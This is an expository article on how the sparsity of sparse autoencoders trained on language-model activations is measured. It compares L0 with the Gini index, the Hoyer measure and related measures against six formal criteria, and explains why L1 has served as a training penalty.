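# Measuring the sparsity of sparse autoencoders: L0 and its alternatives

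## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its sparsity is usually reported

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called the activation vector. The SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of only a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name. They nearly always measure this sparsity by L0, the number of directions used in the sum. Other measures of sparsity do not always agree with L0.

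A model's individual neurons are poor units of explanation. In the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains such mixtures by superposition. A network can represent more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and the directions are nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

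In this picture, the activation vector at the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). A corpus covers a vast number of concepts, though each passage touches on only a handful, so recovering the features means looking for more directions than the vector has dimensions. This problem has no unique answer in general, because many different weighted sums give the same vector. Recovery is possible only because most weights are required to be zero, so it matters how one measures sparsity.

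In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reviewed several disappointing results for SAEs and found that simple baselines beat them at detecting or steering concepts that the researcher names in advance. They argue that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector of $n$ numbers. The SAE has one hidden layer of $D$ units, and it computes

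$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes $D$ different weighted sums of the input, and the function $\sigma$ then sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up the directions $d_i$, each in the amount $f_i(x)$. (Some papers leave out the subtraction of $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the encoder. Nothing hangs on it, because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the difference.)

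Each hidden unit is a latent, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation on the token. The vector $f(x)$ of all $D$ activations is the code for that token. The directions $d_i$, usually of length 1, form the dictionary, and $D$ is its width. Widths are large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of dictionaries for the Qwen language models, has about 64,000 latents for a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. OpenAI researchers had trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 by 2024.

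Researchers assume that the model under study has features, and a latent in the SAE may or may not capture one of them. Older papers use "feature" for both. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined is a good match for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small, averaged over billions of tokens:

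$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The third is optional and is mostly used to revive latents that have stopped firing. The first two terms trade off against each other, since a code with more active latents can nearly always reconstruct $x$ more closely.

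### L0, mean L0 and firing frequency

The L0 of a code is the number of its entries that are not zero. Activations in these designs are never negative, so

$$L_0(f(x)) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > 0]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. An entry of 0.001 adds exactly as much to the total as an entry of 50.

Papers usually report L0 as an average over a large sample of tokens. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines the L0 of an SAE as this mean. L0 has since come to be used in naming SAEs. For example, the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have names that end in "W32K-L0_50" or "W128K-L0_100", which give their width and L0.

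A second statistic looks at the dictionary one latent at a time. The firing frequency $p_i$ of latent $i$ is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. For a sample of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, exchanging the order of two sums connects the two quantities:

$$\text{mean } L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0] = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0]\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i$$

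Mean L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. In a table with a row for each token, a column for each latent and a tick wherever a latent fires, counting the ticks by row or by column gives the same total. Dividing that total by the number of tokens gives mean L0 from the rows and the sum of the firing frequencies from the columns. The two are equal even if the latents don't fire independently. For example, one of the toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* has five artificial features that each fire with probability 0.4, and one of them is correlated with all the others. The average number active is still 5 × 0.4 = 2.

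The average firing frequency is mean L0 divided by width, so in a dictionary of 16,384 latents with a mean L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens. If the width grows and mean L0 stays the same, this average falls. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, every dictionary has 50 active latents per token, and the wider dictionaries have lower firing frequencies than the narrower ones. Mean L0 also limits the number of frequent latents. If it is 50, fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens, whatever the width.

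Within such limits, the same mean can result from very different distributions of firing rates, which would also be very different to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a synthetic test bed of 16,384 features in which 34 are active per sample on average, with base firing probabilities that fall from 0.4 to 0.0005. The mean would also be 34 if 85 features each fired on 40% of samples and the rest never fired, or if every feature fired on about 0.2% of samples.

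### How the common designs set sparsity

Four designs account for most of the dictionaries in the literature. They differ in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty.

The original ReLU design sets negative values to zero and penalises the L1 norm, which is the sum of the code's entries. A larger $\lambda$ therefore lowers L0 indirectly, but it also shrinks the activations that remain. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to GPT-4. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at $k$ without a penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $k$ fixes only the average L0 and some tokens can use more latents than others. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues,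 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes values below it. It penalises L0 directly, with an approximate gradient because a count has no useful gradient.

In practice, researchers set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but with the other two, in their basic form, they choose $\lambda$ and measure L0 after training. This makes like-for-like comparison difficult. Bussmann and colleagues complained that the first JumpReLU evaluations compared dictionaries with quite different L0, because each was whichever dictionary in a sweep came closest to the desired sparsity. A penalty on the squared gap between L0 and a target value reduces this problem, and JumpReLU dictionaries with a stated target are now common. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained theirs for targets of 80 and 160 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

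### The sparsity–reconstruction plot

Since it is easy to lower either error or L0 by letting the other rise, researchers report the two together on a sparsity–reconstruction plot. *Jumping Ahead* is typical. It fixes the design and the width (131,000 latents), trains a series of dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and plots each as a point, with mean L0 on the horizontal axis and a measure of reconstruction on the vertical. It then joins the points into a curve.

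The vertical axis varies from paper to paper. Some papers plot the squared error, or that error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. Others replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ inside the language model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. A popular version of this last measure, "loss recovered", is 0% for a reconstruction that is always zero and 100% for a perfect one. Scores tend to be high because zeroing a layer's output damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does much better. The 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

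The choice of axis can change the shape of the curve. He and colleagues found that, at fixed width, the larger of their two L0 targets barely changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the language model's predictions.

On this plot, the better dictionary is the one with lower error at the same L0, or with fewer active latents at the same error. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares designs on the small language model Pythia-160M at an L0 of about 32, and reports that ReLU explains 84% of the variance, TopK 90% and BatchTopK 91%. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a forerunner of JumpReLU, reached comparable fidelity to the ReLU design with half as many active latents. When one design has lower error than another at every value of L0, researchers call it a Pareto improvement, and for some years most papers on new designs used such an improvement as their main evidence.

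Such comparisons are fair only at equal width. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily because it has more directions to choose from. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation vector would score perfectly on both sparsity and error, using just one latent per token and making no error, but it would amount to a lookup table and explain nothing.

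Even at equal width, a dictionary can have a better position on the plot without having better latents. A matching-pursuit design, which picks its latents one after another instead of all at once, had the highest score in that comparison on Pythia-160M, at 96%. But more than a quarter of its dictionary was unusable, and it contained 874 duplicate directions. On synthetic data, where the right answer is known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this design reconstructs well by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) saw the reverse in *SAEBench*, which compared over 200 dictionaries. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to work on their own, looked slightly worse on the usual measures but separated concepts much better. They call the plot "necessary but not sufficient" and advise testing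 any new method across L0 values from 20 to 200, because many other scores also change with sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not consider the plot a sound test, because they think a dictionary has one correct L0.

These objections mostly concern what the plot omits or which L0 to aim for. They don't question the use of L0 as the horizontal axis, though it is not hard to construct cases where L0 is a misleading measure of sparsity.

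### Two codes of nearly equal energy

Suppose two codes, P and Q, come from a dictionary of width 16,384. P has four entries of 4, Q has one entry of 8 and four of 0.1, and all other entries in both are zero. The energy of a code is the sum of its squared entries, so P and Q have nearly equal energy, at 64 and 64.04.

| | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
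| Zero entries | 16,380 | 16,379 |
| Energy | 64 | 64.04 |
| Share of energy in the largest entry | 25% | 99.94% |
| L0 | 4 | 5 |

P is the sparser code by L0, but most readers would call Q sparser. One could describe Q by naming a single latent and perhaps mentioning a few small entries, whereas a description of P would have to include all four of its equally active latents. The reconstructions support this view. If the decoder directions are orthogonal and have length 1, deleting all four small entries of Q moves the reconstruction by a distance of 0.2, against a total length of about 8, while deleting any one entry of P moves it by 4.

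Mean L0 leaves several questions open. One is whether an entry of 0.1 should count as active and, if not, where the cut-off belongs. If size matters, we also need to decide how to weigh one large entry against several middling ones, and what properties a trustworthy measure should have. Mean L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so a latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds as much as 400 latents that fire on 0.1% each, though the two may not be equally hard to interpret. The mean also doesn't show how activity varies across tokens. It is 50 when every token uses 50 latents, and also when half use 10 and half use 90. It is also unclear whether a given model has a right value or only a trade-off, and whether a different measure would change which dictionary a researcher should pick.

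## Six requirements for a sparsity measure, and which measures meet them

L0 ranks code P as sparser than code Q, but most readers would rank them the other way. One way to settle such disagreements is to specify how any sparsity measure should behave and then test the candidates. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) did this for signal processing. It tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all.

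The six criteria come from the study of wealth. Four go back to the economist Hugh Dalton, who asked in 1920 how a measure of inequality should behave. Rickard and a colleague added the other two in 2004. The criteria apply to a code if we treat each latent as a person and its activation as that person's wealth. A sparse code then corresponds to a society in which a few people own nearly everything.

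### The six criteria

Let $S(c)$ be the score that a measure gives to a code $c = (c_1, \dots, c_N)$ with no negative entries, where a higher score means a sparser code.

1. Robin Hood: taking from the rich and giving to the poor lowers sparsity, provided the two do not change places. If $c_i > c_j$ and $0 < \alpha < (c_i - c_j)/2$, then $S(\dots, c_i - \alpha, \dots, c_j + \alpha, \dots) < S(c)$. So [0, 2, 3, 4] must score lower than [0, 1, 3, 5].
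2. Scaling: multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor changes nothing. $S(\alpha c) = S(c)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, so [0, 2, 6, 10] must score the same as [0, 1, 3, 5].
3. Rising Tide: giving everyone the same sum lowers sparsity, because the old differences matter less. $S(c + \alpha) < S(c)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, unless all entries were equal to begin with. So [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] must score lower than [1, 3, 5].
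4. Cloning: merging a population with an identical twin changes nothing. $S(c, c) = S(c)$, and likewise for more copies, so [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] must score the same as [0, 1, 3, 5].
5. Bill Gates: once one person is rich enough, making that person richer still raises sparsity. For each $i$ there is a $\beta > 0$ such that $S(\dots, c_i + \beta + \alpha, \dots) > S(\dots, c_i + \beta, \dots)$ for every $\alpha > 0$. So [0, 1, 3, 20] must score higher than [0, 1, 3, 5].
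6. Babies: newcomers with no wealth raise sparsity. $S(c, 0) > S(c)$, so [0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5] must score higher than [0, 1, 3, 5].

### Gini and Hoyer

The Gini index is the economists' usual measure of income inequality. Sort the entries from smallest to largest and write $c_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th. Then

$$\text{Gini}(c) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c \rVert_1}\left(\frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

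where $\lVert c \rVert_1$ is the L1 norm. There is also a picture behind the formula. Plot the share of total wealth that the poorest 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the population own. If everyone owns the same amount, the plot is a straight diagonal, and otherwise it sags below. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

The Hoyer measure, which Patrik Hoyer introduced in 2004 in work on matrix factorisation, compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm, the square root of the energy:

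$$\text{Hoyer}(c) = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \lVert c \rVert_1 / \lVert c \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

The ratio of the norms is $\sqrt{N}$ when all entries are equal and 1 when only one entry is non-zero, so the score runs from 0 for a perfectly even code to 1 for a code with one active entry.

Here are the six tests again, applied to L0 as SAE researchers use it (the number of non-zero entries, so lower is sparser) and to the two new measures.

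| Criterion | Change to the code | Sparsity should | L0 | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | [0,1,3,5] → [0,2,3,4] | fall | 3 → 3 | 0.472 → 0.361 | 0.479 → 0.329 |
| Scaling | [0,1,3,5] → [0,2,6,10] | stay | 3 → 3 | 0.472 → 0.472 | 0.479 → 0.479 |
| Rising Tide | [1,3,5] → [1.5,3.5,5.5] | fall | 3 → 3 | 0.296 → 0.254 | 0.288 → 0.222 |
| Cloning | [0,1,3,5] → [0,0,1,1,3,3,5,5] | stay | 3 → 6 | 0.472 → 0.472 | 0.479 → 0.370 |
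| Bill Gates | [0,1,3,5] → [0,1,3,20] | rise | 3 → 3 | 0.472 → 0.646 | 0.479 → 0.815 |
| Babies | [0,1,3,5] → [0,0,0,1,3,5] | rise | 3 → 3 | 0.472 → 0.648 | 0.479 → 0.640 |

### How the fifteen measures fare

The next table shows which requirements each measure meets, according to Hurley and Rickard. They put a minus sign in front of several measures so that a higher score always means a sparser code. The two ticks in brackets correct what appear to be errors in their table.

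| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, as the number of zeros | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Thresholded L0, as the number of entries at or below $\epsilon$ | | | | | | ✓ |
| Minus the L1 norm | | | ✓ | | | |
| Minus the Lp quasi-norm, $0<p<1$ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| L2 norm divided by L1 norm | ✓ | ✓ | (✓) | | ✓ | |
| $-\sum_j \tanh((a c_j)^b)$ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
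| $-\sum_j \log(1 + c_j^2)$ | | | ✓ | | | |
| Kurtosis, $\sum_j c_j^4 / (\sum_j c_j^2)^2$ | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| One minus the shortest interval that holds a fraction $\theta$ of the entries, relative to their full range | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| $-\sum_j c_j^p$ over non-zero entries, $p<0$ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Gaussian entropy, $-\sum_j \log c_j^2$ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Shannon entropy of the entries' energy shares | | (✓) | | | | |
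| Modified Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j c_j \log c_j^2$ | | | | | | |
| Hoyer | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gini | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

L0 passes two of the six criteria, Scaling and Babies, but whether it passes Babies depends on how it is defined. Hurley and Rickard define it as the number of zeros, which goes up when a zero is added. SAE researchers count the non-zero entries, and adding a zero doesn't change that count, so their L0 passes only Scaling. Dividing their count by the SAE's width gives the fraction of latents that are active, which passes Scaling, Cloning and Babies but fails the other three.

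Kurtosis measures how peaked a distribution is, and it fails Robin Hood. Moving 0.01 from the middle entry of [0.3, 1, 2] to the smallest gives [0.31, 0.99, 2], which is more equal, yet the kurtosis rises from 0.656 to 0.659. This happens because the fourth powers make the largest entry dominate the numerator, while the transfer slightly reduces the energy in the denominator.

Hurley and Rickard also compared the measures on random data. They first drew increasingly long vectors from one Poisson distribution, expecting a good measure to converge as the vectors grew. Only Gini, Hoyer and kurtosis did. They then filled vectors with zeros and ones and raised the share of zeros. Kurtosis hardly changed until the vectors were nearly all zeros, then rose sharply. This happens because $k$ equal entries have a kurtosis of $1/k$. Going from 1,000 ones to 500 raises it only from 0.001 to 0.002, and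 most of the rise to 1 comes when only a few ones are left.

### Three criteria imply the other three

A tally of passes is a poor guide, because the criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that passes Robin Hood and Scaling also passes Bill Gates. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take a fraction $\Delta$ of every entry except the largest and give it all to the largest. Each transfer is a Robin Hood step in reverse, so each one raises sparsity.
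2. Divide the whole code by $1 - \Delta$. By Scaling, sparsity does not change. The smaller entries return to their original values, and the largest has grown by $\alpha = \Delta \lVert c \rVert_1 / (1 - \Delta)$.
3. Choose $\Delta$ to produce whatever $\alpha$ is needed. To enrich an entry that is not the largest, first add a $\beta$ big enough to make it the largest.

With [0, 1, 3, 5] and $\Delta = 0.625$, the first step gives [0, 0.375, 1.125, 7.5] and the second gives [0, 1, 3, 20], exactly the Bill Gates test. (The argument needs at least one other non-zero entry. If only one latent is active, enriching it is pure scaling, and no measure can satisfy both criteria.)

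Rising Tide also follows from Robin Hood and Scaling. Adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] and rescaling to the old total of 9 gives [1.29, 3, 4.71], which is the same as a Robin Hood transfer of 0.29 from the largest entry to the smallest. In general, adding a constant and rescaling to the old total moves every entry towards the average, which amounts to transfers from entries above the average to entries below it. The ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm must therefore pass Rising Tide, although Hurley and Rickard mark it as failing. They mark the Hoyer measure as passing, but at any fixed length it is an increasing function of that ratio, so the two measures must get the same result.

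Their second theorem derives Babies from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. The proof starts with $N+1$ copies of a code with $N$ entries, which by Cloning are together as sparse as the original. It sets one copy to zero and divides each of its entries equally among the matching entries in the other $N$ copies, so that each $c_i$ becomes $c_i + c_i/N$. These transfers are reverse Robin Hood steps, so they increase sparsity. After rescaling, the result is $N$ copies of the original code with one zero added to each. By Cloning, this is as sparse as a single copy with one added zero, so adding a zero makes the code sparser.

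Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning therefore carry all the weight, and Hoyer's only failure is on one of them. The failure is also easy to repair. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), who wanted to know how many weights they could prune from a network, define the PQ Index in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*:

$$I_{p,q}(c) = 1 - N^{\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{p}}\, \frac{\lVert c \rVert_p}{\lVert c \rVert_q}, \qquad 0 < p \le 1 < q$$

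"Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective" proves that the PQ Index meets all six criteria, so the Gini index is not the only measure that does. With $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the PQ Index is $1 - (\lVert c \rVert_1 / \lVert c \rVert_2)/\sqrt{N}$, which is the Hoyer measure with a different normalisation. Cloning multiplies both the ratio of the norms and $\sqrt{N}$ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the PQ Index doesn't change. The Hoyer measure fails only the cloning criterion, and this hardly matters at a width of 16,384, where the two measures differ by a factor of 128/127.

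### Scores at the width of a real dictionary

Suppose $k$ latents out of $D$ are active and all have the same activation. In the Gini formula each active entry holds a share $1/k$ of the total, and the active entries occupy the top $k$ ranks, where $N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}$ takes the values $\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{3}{2}, \dots, k - \tfrac{1}{2}$. (The $k$ in the formula is a rank, and here it runs from $D$ down to $D - k + 1$.) Those values add up to $k^2/2$, so

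$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2 \cdot \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{k^2/2}{D} = 1 - \frac{k}{D}$$

For Hoyer, the L1 norm is $k$ times the common activation and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{k}$ times it, so the ratio is $\sqrt{k}$ and

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{D} - 1}$$

On such flat codes, Gini is just L0 in another form, squeezed into a narrow range.

| Active latents out of 16,384 | L0 | Gini | Hoyer | Kurtosis |
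|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.997 | 0.952 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.929 | 0.010 |

Doubling the number of active latents changes Gini by only 0.003, although it makes a large difference to anyone who has to read them. $1 - \text{Gini}$ doubles, so the information is still there, but a table with two decimal places would hide most of it. Kurtosis meets only three criteria, but it halves when the number of active latents doubles, and it doesn't depend on the width.

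For the codes that are not flat, Gini and Hoyer match the reader's judgment. Code Q scores higher than code P on both measures, with 0.99992 against 0.99976 on Gini and 0.9996 against 0.992 on Hoyer.

### Testing the criteria on dictionaries

A good score on these criteria matters only if each criterion makes sense for latents. Robin Hood seems the easiest to accept. If one latent dominates a code, naming only that latent describes the code almost completely, and evening out the activations makes that description less complete. When activation moves from a stronger latent to a weaker one, L0 changes only if the weaker one was at zero, so it doesn't measure how evenly activation is spread among the latents that are already active.

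L0's failure on Rising Tide, by contrast, matters little for real SAE codes. L0 fails on [1, 3, 5] because all three entries are already active, so adding a constant to each leaves the count at 3. In a real SAE code nearly all entries are zero, and adding a constant to each would raise L0 from 50 to 16,384, for example.

The Babies criterion is harder to defend. Adding 16,384 dead latents, which never fire, to a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 50 active per token doesn't change the reconstructions, the active latents or the effort of reading them. But when all active latents have equal activations, the addition raises Gini from 0.997 to 0.998 and Hoyer from 0.952 to 0.966. A researcher could therefore improve either score by adding useless latents. Excluding dead latents from the calculation prevents this, but live latents that fire very rarely can still raise the scores. L0 fails this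 criterion because adding dead latents doesn't change it, which is an advantage here.

The cloning requirement, that duplicating every coefficient should leave the score unchanged, is similarly doubtful for latents. If every latent is given a twin with the same direction, and the two split the activation equally, the reconstruction and the Gini index stay the same but L0 doubles. Economists want a measure to ignore copying because they compare countries of different sizes. Hurley and Rickard want this because the score of a growing sample from one distribution should converge, although they call the criterion "somewhat controversial". But latents are not interchangeable draws from a distribution. Each has its own direction and meaning, and a second copy is a defect that somebody must notice and discard. The matching-pursuit dictionary with 874 duplicate directions should not benefit from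 a measure that ignores copying.

Scaling is easier to justify, because different layers and models produce activations of very different sizes, and a comparison of sparsity shouldn't depend on the units. It also matters in training, where a network can reduce an L1 penalty by making all its activations smaller, whether or not they become more selective. But scale invariance is a drawback if small activations may be noise. A token on which 50 latents fire at 0.01 gets the same score as one on which they fire at 10, though it may be fairer to say that nothing fired on the first. A measure with a threshold in absolute units, such as thresholded L0, can distinguish the two only because it fails Scaling. Dalton himself thought that raising everyone's income by the same proportion should reduce inequality, but later economists replaced his version of the criterion.

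L0 has a stronger form of invariance that Gini and Hoyer lack. If one latent's activations double and its decoder direction halves in length, the reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but Gini and Hoyer change. These two scores are meaningful only if all decoder directions have the same length, which is one more reason for the usual practice of fixing that length at 1.

### Gini and Hoyer in recent work

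Researchers have turned to these measures mainly where L0 is of no use. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, train autoencoders whose latents multiply two weighted sums of the input. Such latents have no cut-off that sets small values to zero, so nearly all of them are active on every token. Dooms and Gauderis penalise the Hoyer density instead, which is one minus the Hoyer measure:

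$$\text{density}(z) = \frac{\lVert z \rVert_1 / \lVert z \rVert_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

They chose it over a norm because penalising a norm rewards shrinking the activations, which can leave latents dead. They also apply it to each latent across tokens, whereas L0 counts the latents active on one token. The vector $z$ holds one latent's activations on $n$ tokens, so the penalty favours latents that fire selectively.

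In a small Qwen model, they cut the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction. A latent that fires with equal strength on $k$ of $n$ tokens has a density of $(\sqrt{k} - 1)/(\sqrt{n} - 1)$, or roughly the square root of its firing frequency. (The paper gives $k/n$ as the upper limit, which is too low.) A density of 0.6 thus corresponds to firing on about 36% of tokens, and 0.2 to about 4%. About 2% of the latents stayed dense even under a penalty ten times stronger.

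A follow-up by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, deliberately drops the Rising Tide requirement. It subtracts a learned offset from each latent's activations before computing the density. Adding a constant to the activations then doesn't change the density, because the offset can absorb it, and a latent whose activation is usually 3 counts as sparse. The strength of the penalty also affects which latents a researcher ends up reading. Between autoencoders that differed only in penalty strength, individual latents agreed by 15–50%, even though the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels.

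*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tested a scale-invariant penalty on ordinary TopK dictionaries. The dictionaries had 8,192 latents and were trained on three image models and two datasets, with $k$ at 32, 64 or 128. The penalty was the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm of the activations before TopK selects among them. The square of this ratio is a common estimate of how many entries are effectively active. L0 is $k$ with or without the penalty, so it could not have shown any difference. But the monosemanticity score, which measures how much the images that most strongly activate a latent resemble one another, rose in nearly all of the 18 settings. For a supervised image classifier at $k = 32$, it rose from 0.346 to 0.414.

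That result supports the idea that concentration matters beyond the count, but Jacquier and colleagues got higher monosemanticity with a cruder penalty, the plain L1 norm applied only to the activations that TopK was about to discard. It beat the ratio on monosemanticity in all 18 settings, reaching 0.474 in the example above, while the ratio gave better reconstruction in all 18. The two penalties act on different parts of the code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the measure. Still, the ratio meets four criteria and the L1 norm only one, yet the ratio did not produce more interpretable latents. The ratio also tended to produce more dead latents. For one model and dataset at $k = 64$, it raised their number from 140 to 254, whereas the L1 penalty reduced it to 83.

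L0 also fails on language models' hidden states, because their entries are almost never exactly zero. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) define both Gini and Hoyer for these states, using absolute values because the entries can be negative. They found that the last hidden state becomes sparser as the task gets harder. The Hoyer measure had a correlation above 0.89 with difficulty across the five levels of a set of 500 mathematics problems, and it also rose when they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions. The trend is clear in averages over many problems but noisy for single problems, and in an earlier layer it was weak or reversed on related measures. They also report the average absolute activation, but compare it only within one model and layer because it depends on scale.

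### Is sparsity a kind of inequality?

Hurley and Rickard start from the intuition that in a sparse code a few entries hold most of the energy. If that is what sparsity means, inequality is the right model for it, and ranking Q above P counts in favour of that model. But inequality depends on the total number of latents, which doesn't affect how much work it takes to read a code. On flat codes from the two Qwen-Scope dictionaries whose names end in "W32K-L0_50" and "W128K-L0_100", Gini is 0.998 and 0.999 respectively. The second therefore counts as sparser, although a reader has twice as many latents to interpret on every token.

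Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016) ran into a related problem with networks in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*. Arrange 1,000 people in a ring so that each knows only two neighbours. The network has 1,000 links out of a possible 499,500 and is sparse by any ordinary standard, but everyone has the same number of links, so the Gini index is 0. Their remedy is to measure against capacity. If $T$ is the total number of links, counted once from each end, and $T_1$ the most there could be, they use

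$$1 - \frac{T}{T_1}\,(1 - \text{Gini})$$

which is 0.998 for the ring. The same trap awaits anyone who computes the Gini index of a dictionary's firing frequencies. If 16,384 latents each fire on 0.2% of tokens, it is 0, even though only about 33 are active at a time. With mean L0 as $T$ and the width as $T_1$, the corrected index is again 0.998.

Gini and Hoyer, which measure inequality, are also undefined for a token on which no latent fires, because both divide by zero. L0 for such a token is 0, the sparsest value possible. Diao and colleagues remark that an all-zero vector is sparse if one counts its important elements and dense if one looks at how its energy is distributed.

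Some of these objections disappear if one keeps Robin Hood and Scaling and drops Cloning and Babies. Multiplying $1 - \text{Gini}$ by the width does this. With the entries sorted from largest to smallest as $c_{[1]}, c_{[2]}, \dots$, the result is

$$D\,(1 - \text{Gini}) = \frac{\sum_j (2j - 1)\, c_{[j]}}{\lVert c \rVert_1}$$

which equals $k$ for a flat code with $k$ active latents at any width. It gives 4 for code P and 1.24 for code Q. But the weights $2j - 1$ grow with rank, so a long tail of small entries counts for a great deal. Hurley and Rickard regard this as a virtue, because they want a change in any small coefficient to show in the score. For a code with one entry of 8 and 400 entries of 0.1, where the largest entry holds 94% of the energy, the formula gives 335. The square of the L1-to-L2 ratio, which passes and fails the same criteria, gives 34.

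## L1, Lp quasi-norms and other smooth stand-ins for L0

A sparsity measure can be used to compare finished dictionaries or as a penalty during training. For comparison, it only needs to rank the dictionaries sensibly. A penalty also needs a useful gradient, because training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. L0 is the usual measure for comparison but is awkward to use as a penalty. For years, researchers therefore trained dictionaries to lower the L1 norm or some other smooth formula, and then reported L0. Several defects of those dictionaries come from the difference between the training penalty and L0.

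### Why L1 took the place of L0

L0 gives no useful gradient because it is flat almost everywhere. When a latent's activation falls from 3 to 2.9, the count stays the same, so the slope is zero. The count changes only when an activation reaches or leaves zero, and there it jumps. Trying every combination of latents is also infeasible, because there are about $10^{146}$ ways to choose 50 latents out of 16,384. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

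The L1 norm has a slope of 1 at every positive activation, so it always pulls downwards. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, describe it as the tightest convex relaxation of L0. Take a single latent whose activation lies between 0 and 1. Its L0 is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so the highest convex function that stays at or below L0 is the line from 0 to 1, and that line is the activation itself. Convexity is valuable because a convex problem has no false minima in which a search can get stuck. With a fixed dictionary, squared error plus L1 is convex in the code. (It stops being convex once training adjusts the dictionary as well.)

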